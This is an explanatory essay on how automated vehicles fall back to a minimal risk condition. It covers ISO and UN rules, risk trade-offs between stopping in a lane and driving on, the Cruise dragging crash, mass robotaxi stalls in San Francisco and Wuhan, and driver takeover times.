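The table assumes that both vehicles start at 100 km/h and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. In the last row, the front car brakes harder than the driver behind, so the gap is instead the difference between the two stopping distances.

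| Braking by the car in front (m/s²) | Distance to standstill | Time to standstill | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 193 m | 13.9 s | 3 m |
| 4 | 96 m | 6.9 s | 14 m |
| 8 | 48 m | 3.5 s | 58 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of 28 metres. That is enough if the car in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but far too little if it brakes at 8. But the gentler stop takes twice the distance, and if the front car's forward view has failed, it covers all of that distance without seeing what is ahead.

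Simulation also suggests that simply braking can be unsafe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* followed a simulation study by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback can be considered unsafe. The study covered one type of stop on one type of road, and does not show how much safer another stop would have been.

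Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to warn others by turning on its hazard lights when the manoeuvre starts. On most cars the indicators use the same lamps, so a car that still has to cross a lane should indicate first and turn on its hazard lights afterwards. Once the car has stopped, the system has to keep it stationary, normally with the parking brake. Kröger and Brettin report that under ISO 23793-1, a person must always be involved before the car resumes its trip.

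None of this works if the fault that started the manoeuvre has also disabled the brakes. Designers therefore duplicate the parts that a stop needs, including the power supply, the brake control, the steering control and a computer to command them. The main computer can regularly send the backup an updated escape path to follow if the main computer fails. But the path soon goes out of date, because another car at 100 km/h travels more than 190 metres during a 6.9-second stop. The backup therefore also needs a working sensor to check that the path is still clear. According to the teleoperation study, a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

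Duplicate hardware doesn't help when the problem is a functional insufficiency, because the stop may depend on the same learned model that made it necessary. More complex stopping maneuvers rely more heavily on that model.

### Four places to stop

ISO 23793-1 divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). In a straight stop the car brakes without steering to follow the lane, and in an in-lane stop it follows the lane while braking. ISO registered a second part for the road shoulder stop (type 3) in August 2024, and Kröger and Brettin still describe it as a draft two years later.

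The difference between the first two types matters even on a gentle bend. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that takes 96 metres to stop with its wheels straight ends up about 4.6 metres to the side of its intended path, which is more than the width of a lane.

| Stopping place | ISO class | What the car must still do | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Straight stop or in-lane stop | Brake; for the in-lane stop, also find the lane and steer | The car blocks a live lane |
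| At the edge of the lane | In-lane stop, if the car stays inside the lane | Also locate the edge and anything standing there | Other drivers may try to squeeze past |
| On the shoulder | Road shoulder stop | Also check that the shoulder is wide enough and empty, and change lanes if necessary | Fast traffic passes close by |
| At the next exit or parking place | None of these three types | Drive on in a degraded mode, perhaps for minutes | Errors on the way there |

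A car stopped on the shoulder can still be hit, even though traffic isn't supposed to use it. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) covers a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks by travelling along the hard shoulder. It gives a collision between this vehicle and a car that has made an emergency stop there the worst controllability rating, C3, because the people in the stopped car have very little chance to react. An automated car must also check that nobody is already on the shoulder changing a tyre before it pulls in. A geometric detector like the one in the previous section would suit this check.

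The best way to stop depends partly on what triggered the stop. In *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British Standards Institution (BSI), a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt immediately. BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) sets out a procedure for making this choice. Developers rate the risk of each manoeuvre and each stopping place separately, then use what they know about the trigger to choose the combination with the lowest total risk, which may rule out the safest stopping place if reaching it requires too dangerous a manoeuvre.

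### Six hundred metres to a refuge

Suppose an automated car is doing 90 km/h in the slow lane of a motorway without a hard shoulder when mud covers part of its forward camera. The next refuge, a short bay for broken-down vehicles, is 600 metres ahead. The car can stop in its lane now, or slow to 60 km/h and drive on to the refuge.

If the car stops in the lane, it will stand there until someone moves it, say 15 minutes later. With 600 vehicles an hour in that lane, 150 drivers will have to notice it and either stop or go round. If it drives on instead, it will reach the refuge in about 36 seconds. Only about two vehicles will catch up with it in that time, closing on it at 30 km/h instead of 90. The main danger is then in front, where the car may fail to see a slower vehicle or the end of a queue.

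Let *N* be the number of vehicles that reach the stopped car and *h* the chance that any one of them hits it. Let *E* be the chance that something in the next 600 metres requires the car to react, and *m* the chance that its degraded perception misses that thing. If the collisions would be about equally severe, driving on is better when

E × m < N × h

Nobody has reliable values for most of these quantities, so the numbers in the table are invented. They show how the answer changes.

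| Situation | N | h | E | Drive on if m is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic, dirty camera | 150 | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 3% |
| Quiet night, dirty camera | 15 | 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 0.75% |
| Steady traffic, fog | 150 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30% |

If the dirty camera causes the car to miss 2% of what it should react to, the car should drive to the refuge in steady traffic but stop in its lane on a quiet night. The answer for a quiet night could change, because drivers at night may be tired and see a stationary car late. If this makes each of them five times as likely to hit it, the threshold for stopping rises to 3.75% and the car should drive to the refuge instead.

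The cause of the perception loss matters as well as its size. Suppose *m* is 10%. If the cause is mud, the car should stop, because the drivers behind it can still see. If the cause is fog, the car should continue slowly to the refuge, because the drivers behind also have trouble seeing and a stationary car is in much more danger. If the car has lost its entire forward view, *m* is close to 100% and the car should stop immediately in all three situations. It will travel another 78 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared.

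Other losses matter only in certain positions. A failed rear sensor hardly affects a car already in the slow lane next to the refuge, but it may prevent a car in the middle lane from getting there. A model that still detects obstacles but can't tell a box from a tyre is a serious problem in town and a smaller one here, because the car should brake for either.

This choice depends on how much traffic is behind the car, how well those drivers can see, how far away the refuge is, whether it is free, the car's miss rate at the lower speed, and how long it would have to wait for help. The map supplies the distance, and a rear radar can count vehicles. An uncertainty wrapper could supply an upper limit for the miss rate if engineers have tested the system with a similarly dirty lens. Only the operator is likely to know the wait. In steady traffic, cutting the wait from 15 minutes to three lowers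 the miss-rate threshold from 3% to 0.6%, so the car with the 2% miss rate should then stop in its lane.

The formula also omits the severity of a collision, which favours driving on. A stationary car may be hit at 90 km/h, while a car driving on at 60 km/h would hit a stationary obstacle with at most 44% of the energy of that impact, assuming vehicles of similar weight. The formula also omits the chance that the refuge is occupied, which favours stopping. A car that reached an occupied refuge would already have taken the risk of the drive and might still have to stop in a live lane.

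### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two matching texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States and China, decide separately how to put such rules into national law. Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the regulation to the member countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

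The new texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". In an annex to Regulation No. 185, for example, UNECE replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is weaker because a mitigated risk has been reduced, but not necessarily to the minimum.

According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global rules rely on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Most of the driving requirements are qualitative. For instance, the system must not cause a collision and must aim to reduce the severity of one it can't avoid.

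AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes the two kinds of feature that the rules distinguish. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, a person who resumes control when requested. It must check that this person is ready before handing over control, and it must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition if the person is absent or doesn't respond. An ADSF-2 feature works without a fallback user, so it must bring the vehicle to that condition by itself, even if people are on board.

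Where the vehicle should stop is mostly left to guidance. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the requirements set out when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not how to reach it or what the end state is. In the proposed guidance, the vehicle is fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights. Examples include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking place. A vote on the guidance is possible in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

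An earlier draft of the guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for the stop, because ADSF-1 features have a fallback user. SAE objected in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain. SAE seems right, because a bad stopping place remains a problem for longer if nobody in the car can drive it away, which is if anything a reason for a higher standard. Four days later, a separate proposal recommended postponing the guidance's explanation of how the two kinds differ until the next phase of work, because the experts had not fully explored the question (UNECE's *ADS* (2026)).

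Manufacturers must report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition but failed to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that they need not report a vehicle that reached one in an unsafe place, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. A stop in the middle lane of a motorway could therefore count as a success in the statistics.

Governments are discussing changes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a British paper from September 2026 on open questions about the condition, including how to define it, how to assess its risk and what must happen afterwards. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed that a system handing over control must cancel the handover and stop the vehicle if the user isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out.

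### Rules in the EU, China and the United States

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding rules for vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two hubs or while parking. Possible responses to bad weather, failures and the edge of the domain include lower speed, remote intervention and the minimal risk manoeuvre. After the manoeuvre has stopped the car, an operator may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, with the system still driving. At that speed, the 600 metres to the refuge would take six minutes, so the provision is more useful for getting out of a junction or onto an adjacent shoulder.

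The EU has so far limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The Commission now considers it appropriate to lift this limit, starting with automated valet parking, and the March 2026 amendment sets the technical requirements for that use. A car may park itself at no more than 30 km/h and must not hit anything in its path. These requirements are much stricter than the UN's general wording, but a car braking at 4 metres per second squared from 30 km/h stops in less than nine metres, and stopping in a car park seldom endangers anyone.

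China's national standard GB 44721:2026 is more specific than the UN about where the vehicle should stop. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a Level 3 system whose user fails to take over must be capable of changing lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This order is sensible, but the car in the motorway example would still have to determine whether its own failure was severe enough to justify stopping in its lane.

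The United States supported the UN texts but has no federal rule on where an automated vehicle must stop. NHTSA asked for comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) and noted that a country can decline to adopt the finished text if it notifies the UN in writing and gives its reasons. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, partly because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until at least July 2027. State law covers part of the gap. Arizona, for example, requires a fully autonomous vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving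 system fails.

### When the minimal risk is still too high

A minimal-risk stop is the least dangerous option the car has at that moment, but it may still be too dangerous. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a damaged system can reach from the condition people are entitled to expect of it. If a car loses its steering in a tunnel, stopping in its lane may be the safest option left, but its designers may still have failed to make it safe enough.

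In the teleoperation study, a "safe state" is one without unreasonable risk, a stricter standard that a minimal risk condition may not meet. Under the EU rules, whether risk is unreasonable depends on how the overall risk to occupants and other road users compares with that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The comparison covers the whole operation, so an occasional dangerous stop can be acceptable if the vehicle is otherwise safer than a human driver.

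The frequency of such stops therefore matters as much as the danger of each one. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that judges whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable by how often the manoeuvres occur, how risky the stopping position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. In the motorway example, a 15-minute stop in steady traffic had a 0.15% chance of a collision. If a car makes one such stop every 10,000 kilometres, these stops alone cause about one collision every 6.7 million kilometres. Clearing the car within five minutes, or using a model that triggers a third as many stops, would increase that distance to 20 million kilometres.

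## When does stopping create a new danger?

Stopping when a model is in doubt can create new dangers, even though a stationary car can't run into anyone. The motorway example considered one, that other vehicles might hit the stopped car. Robotaxi services have since encountered other dangers. In San Francisco in 2023, a car that had already stopped injured someone further when it moved to what its software treated as a better stopping place.

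### Pulling over with a person underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light at Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the next lane. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal, and she paused in the Nissan's lane because traffic was coming the other way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

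The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the sequence from the car's data in a report for Cruise (2024). Cruise redacted parts of the report and filed it with a California regulator. Times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph (35 km/h) |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, when the car is 6.6 m from the point where it will hit her |
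| −0.25 s | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at about 19 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car into a degraded state, which makes it stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |

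Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by commanding the brakes as soon as she landed, but thought that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. But it judged that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have made the second movement without first finding out what the impact was.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the car's software chose how to respond to a collision based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In some cases the car would stay where it was, and in many others it would pull over out of traffic. In this collision, the software registered a side impact, which called for a milder response than a frontal one, so the car drove on to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

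To locate the impact, the software used the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was so low and so close to the bumper that the lidars detected little of her except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, although she was actually in front of it and then under it. The map also had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place, so the software searched for a better spot to pull over, even though the car was already in that lane and met the requirement.

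The fallback was harmful because Cruise's software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. Its failure to keep recognising her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person when choosing a response. This is the cautious rule for unclear objects described earlier, but applied only to the label. If the software had also treated her position as uncertain, it would have needed a response that was safe whether she was beside the car or in front of it, such as staying still.

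Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The system worked as built, which makes this a functional insufficiency of the kind ISO 21448 covers. The fallback also depended on the same object tracks that had failed before the impact, so it was no more reliable than the driving it replaced. The car finally stopped because a check on its wheels found one turning differently from the rest, as the trapped woman's body resisted the car's motion. The car never detected that a person was trapped. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

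### Waiting before moving again

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed how it detects collisions. The company says that with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October, but this is its own claim about a single crash. There was little chance to see whether the update worked, because Cruise had ceased operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

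Koopman proposes a broader remedy. After a crash, the car should wait for a remote assistant and not move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone who might be under the car, is clear. This would work even if the next misjudgement had nothing to do with side impacts. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a shorter account, concludes that waiting could have avoided the dragging entirely.

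The timings support this. After its first stop, the car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If it had waited just over three seconds, they would have connected before it moved. They would have needed longer to understand the slightly delayed video, but one of them later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

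The obvious cost is a blocked lane. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen to move its cars quickly because the city had criticised earlier robotaxis for standing in traffic. But collisions are rare enough for the cost to be small. NHTSA counted five between Cruise cars and pedestrians in the reports it analysed, so a rule to wait after hitting a pedestrian would have applied five times. Even if collisions with unidentified objects made it fifty, a few minutes' obstruction each time seems a low price. (How well a remote assistant can judge such a scene is a separate matter.)

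### One power cut, a thousand cars

Waiting for a human is a good rule for a single car, but it works less well when hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo product director told a city hearing the cars coped well at first. As the blackout continued into the evening, the cars met more dark junctions and sent more requests. The requests piled up, and the cars stood in the road waiting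 for answers.

It is not clear how many different cars stalled. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis did, which is more than Waymo had in the city by Axios's count. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes what seems to be the same figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so some cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If most of the long stops happened at such signals, there was about one long stop for every four or five successful crossings.

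These cars may all have perceived the junction correctly. Each was following a cautious rule that Waymo had adopted when its fleet was smaller and that had worked in smaller outages. In effect, the rule relied on cars needing help at different times. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stops for two minutes once a day, at random. On average, 1.4 of them are stationary at any moment, and the chance of finding ten or more is about one in 500,000. In a blackout the stops are no longer random, and hundreds of cars can stop within the same hour.

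An event that stops many cars at once can also cut them off from help. Axios reported that the blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, although Waymo's account blames the backlog of requests for help. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

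Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police.

The update fits the threshold formula given earlier. A needless stop does more harm when a hundred other cars have stopped nearby, so a car that knows about the blackout should be less ready to stop. But it will also cross some junctions that a human would previously have checked. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many dangerous crossings the checks prevented, and Waymo's account gives only the number of successful crossings.

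The update is also specific to power cuts, but many cars can get stuck together for other reasons. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, a storm flooded some of the city's streets, and several cars could not find a way through and caused traffic jams before Waymo suspended the service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

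### Wuhan, March 2026

A larger simultaneous stop had happened in China that spring. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March that Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police blamed a "system failure". In a video cited by GDN Online, a traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were involved and that some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic.

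The basic facts are well supported because they come from the police, but the details are less certain. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) describes cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, which would be among the worst places to stop. The police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions passengers who waited for hours and online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

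Such collisions are to be expected. With the steady traffic and clear view assumed in the motorway example, one car standing in its lane for two hours has a 1.2% chance of being hit. With 100 cars, the chance of at least one collision is about 70%. A designer might accept the risk from a single breakdown, but a collision becomes likely if the whole fleet breaks down together.

Nothing in the police's explanation points to a learned model, so the Wuhan incident is evidence about the effects of a mass stop, not about how machine learning causes one. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that the government suspended new robotaxi licences in response.

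### Keeping one cause from stopping every car

The simplest remedy is for the operator to notice the pattern early. On the assumptions above, ten cars stopped at once would be strong evidence of a common cause, long before there were hundreds. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. Waymo seems to have had hours to act. According to Mass Transit (2026), the mayor messaged its chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine, and kept sending locations for the next three hours.

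However, a pause does not clear cars that are already stuck. Each car also needs a way to leave the lane that does not depend on whatever has failed. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *When Stopping Fails*, after reviewing a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. They want a failing car to pull over somewhere safe before it stops.

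A single fallback won't suit both a collision and a dark junction, because the car has reason to doubt different things in each. After a collision, someone may be under the car, so it should stay still. In the Cruise crash, pulling over was the harmful part. At a dark junction, the car may see the kerb as well as ever, so it can move out of the way.

Koopman also argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should require some proof that it could handle an earthquake. That seems right, because an earthquake could cut the power, overload the phone network and block roads when the fire service is busiest. So far these proposals rest on argument, since no published trial compares a fleet that uses them with one that does not.

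### When someone else pays for the stop

A car that stops at a dark junction protects its passengers and anyone who might be crossing, but it may endanger people several streets away. SFCTA found that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the December blackout. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency crews handled at least two of these.

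In the best-known case from Austin, Texas, a robotaxi reportedly stalled in the road in early 2026 near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. It obstructed an ambulance crew until a first responder moved it by hand. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to failures in perception and planning, because the car neither interpreted the scene correctly nor chose a path that left room.

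Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation into Waymo. The company's data show that its cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but emergency services report that the cars repeatedly disrupt their work. Both can be true because crash figures do not include harm from delays, such as a patient waiting 40 minutes for an ambulance.

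The same gap exists in the rule for choosing between stopping in the lane and driving on to a refuge. It compared the risk of hitting something on the way with the risk that another vehicle would hit the stopped car. Let *B* be the number of emergency vehicles the stop is likely to hold up, and *d* the harm of each delay, measured in collisions. Driving on is then better when

E × m < N × h + B × d

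In steady traffic, *N* × *h* was 0.0015 and *E*, the chance of meeting something that requires a reaction, was 5%. If stopping is certain to delay one ambulance, and the delay does a hundredth of the harm of a collision, the right-hand side rises to 0.0115. The car should then drive on as long as its perception would miss no more than 23% of what matters, up from 3%. But people on foot often surround an emergency scene, and if they raise *E* to 50%, the limit falls to 2.3% and the car should wait for someone to direct it. These figures are again invented, but they show why a car near an emergency can't follow a fixed rule to always stop or always clear the lane.

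So it would help if the car could take directions. Tandon and colleagues recommend teaching vehicles to recognise people with authority over traffic, follow their gestures and understand spoken instructions. They cite a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures with almost 97% accuracy in about 0.6 seconds. The tests used a limited set of standard gestures in controlled conditions, without the smoke or bad weather of a real emergency. An error rate of about 3% is also high for an instruction to drive into a crowded scene, and the gesture reader would add another learned model that can be wrong. Tandon and colleagues therefore want the car to report its confidence both in its reading of the gesture and in the person's authority to give it. An independent review found that some robotaxis now respond to traffic police.

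A less ambitious remedy is to make it easy for a firefighter or police officer to move the car. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles, but training helps little if they must then phone the company and nobody answers. Emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold during the blackout before they reached the company, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In Austin, moving the car by hand worked, which supports giving responders controls they can use without the operator's help.

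### Eleven incidents and no denominator

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 publicly documented incidents and sorted each by the part of the driving system that seemed to fail. The parts are perception (detecting and recognising what is around the car), planning (choosing where to go) and control (carrying out the plan). Seven of the incidents are each listed under two parts.

| Category | Incidents | Example |
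|---|---|---|
| Perception | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
| Planning | 6 | Cars sheltering from a storm in Austin partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp |
| Control | 7 | About ten robotaxis stopped together in North Beach |

The categories help show which remedies might apply, but they are guesses made from outside. News reports and hearings describe what a car did but rarely explain why. To a bystander in the December blackout, the cars would have seemed unable to understand a dark traffic light, which suggests a perception failure, but Waymo says many were waiting for a reply.

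The 11 entries also differ from each other. Five come from a single hearing in California. One concerns a food-delivery robot, and in at least two the problem was that the vehicle kept moving. Another covers an unknown number of events, because the city's transport agency had reported that robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops in front of buses and trams. Counting entries therefore gives little evidence of which failure is most common, and Tandon and colleagues call their list a small sample.

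Above all, the public record cannot show how often stopping prevented harm, because a car that blocks an ambulance gets into the news, while one that stops for a shape that turns out to be a child usually does not. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 precautionary stops in a year, of which 100 prevent a collision and 10 obstruct an emergency vehicle. The public record might contain most of the 10 and almost none of the 100, so it would look almost the same if the stops had prevented no collisions.

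## Can a driver inside the vehicle take over in time?

A person in the driver's seat could have moved many of those stranded robotaxis out of the way. Cars sold to the public have a driver, and carmakers rely on that driver in two ways. In a Level 2 car, the driver has to notice problems without being alerted, while in a Level 3 car, the driver has to take over when the car requests it, after not watching the road.

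### The driver who is supposed to be watching

A supervising driver is a useful check because people and camera models tend to fail for different reasons. For example, most drivers immediately recognise a person under an umbrella, whom a model might miss. Suppose the model misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters and the driver is looking elsewhere 5% of the time. If these lapses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in 20,000 encounters. The driver can also catch errors the model makes with confidence, which would not trigger a takeover request.

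Drivers tend to pay less attention as the system gets better. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for long when almost nothing happens. Suppose engineers cut the model's miss rate to one in 10,000, and the driver, rarely seeing it fail, looks away half the time. Together, the model and driver again miss one in 20,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a better model doesn't guarantee a safer car if the safety argument depends on someone watching it.

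Carmakers therefore monitor the driver. Sensors in the steering wheel can detect hands, but a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. A camera that follows the driver's head and eyes gives better evidence of attention. It still can't show whether the driver has understood what they are looking at.

### A planned handover, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed rules for calling a driver back. It covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

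Even when nothing is wrong, the driver has to be in the seat, belted and available. The system judges availability from signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and at least two of these signs must have shown an available driver within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car warns the driver immediately, and if the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation). It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

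How early the car must request a takeover depends on the reason. Planned events are those the system knows about in advance, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit. For these, the request must come early enough that the car could still stop before the event if the driver didn't respond. Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load fallen from a lorry count as unplanned events, and the car only has to request a takeover once it detects them.

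| Time after the request | What the car does if nobody responds |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off films and other distractions on its screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Steps up the warning and adds one the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| About 18 s | Comes to a standstill, if it was doing 120 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² |

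The car may slow down while it waits for the driver to take over, but it shouldn't normally stop. It may skip the wait only after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

The ten seconds are the shortest time the car must wait before it starts the manoeuvre for a driver who doesn't respond. A driver who does respond can end the system's control much sooner, by taking hold of the wheel while looking at the road or the mirrors, or with their head turned towards the driving task. The car checks for these signs of attention, but a driver who has barely looked up can show them all two seconds after the request. From then on the driver is in charge. The car may fade out its steering support gradually and must keep emergency braking available, but it may not switch to a lesser assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This avoids confusion about who is driving, but gives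 the least help to the people who react fastest.

When a driver falls asleep, 30 seconds can pass after the last sign of availability before the system treats the driver as unavailable. It then gives a warning for 15 seconds and a takeover request for ten, so the car can take 55 seconds to begin stopping. At 120 km/h it travels 1.8 kilometres in that time, which is acceptable only because the system is still driving properly.

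These times come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) describes four later supplements, none of which changes the times. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new Regulation No. 185. Further supplements go to a vote in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one of them clarifies what applies when a driver can use the system in several countries.

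### How long people take

The largest collection of evidence is a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control across the experimental conditions, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when they held a device such as a phone or were doing a visual task. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

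An average of 2.7 seconds makes ten look generous. But two of the researchers cautioned in a later talk, Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that they had worked with averages, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that the collisions are found among the outliers. The averages and the spread also rose together. If one task gives a mean of 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1, and another gives 6 with a standard deviation of 2, then allowing for two standard deviations takes 5 seconds in the first case and 10 in the second. (I.e., a design that allows twice the time for the slower task only just keeps up.)

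Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 to take over in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h) when no danger was near. The drivers sometimes watched the road and sometimes read a magazine. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds without the magazine and 6.1 with it, and reading also made the times more variable.

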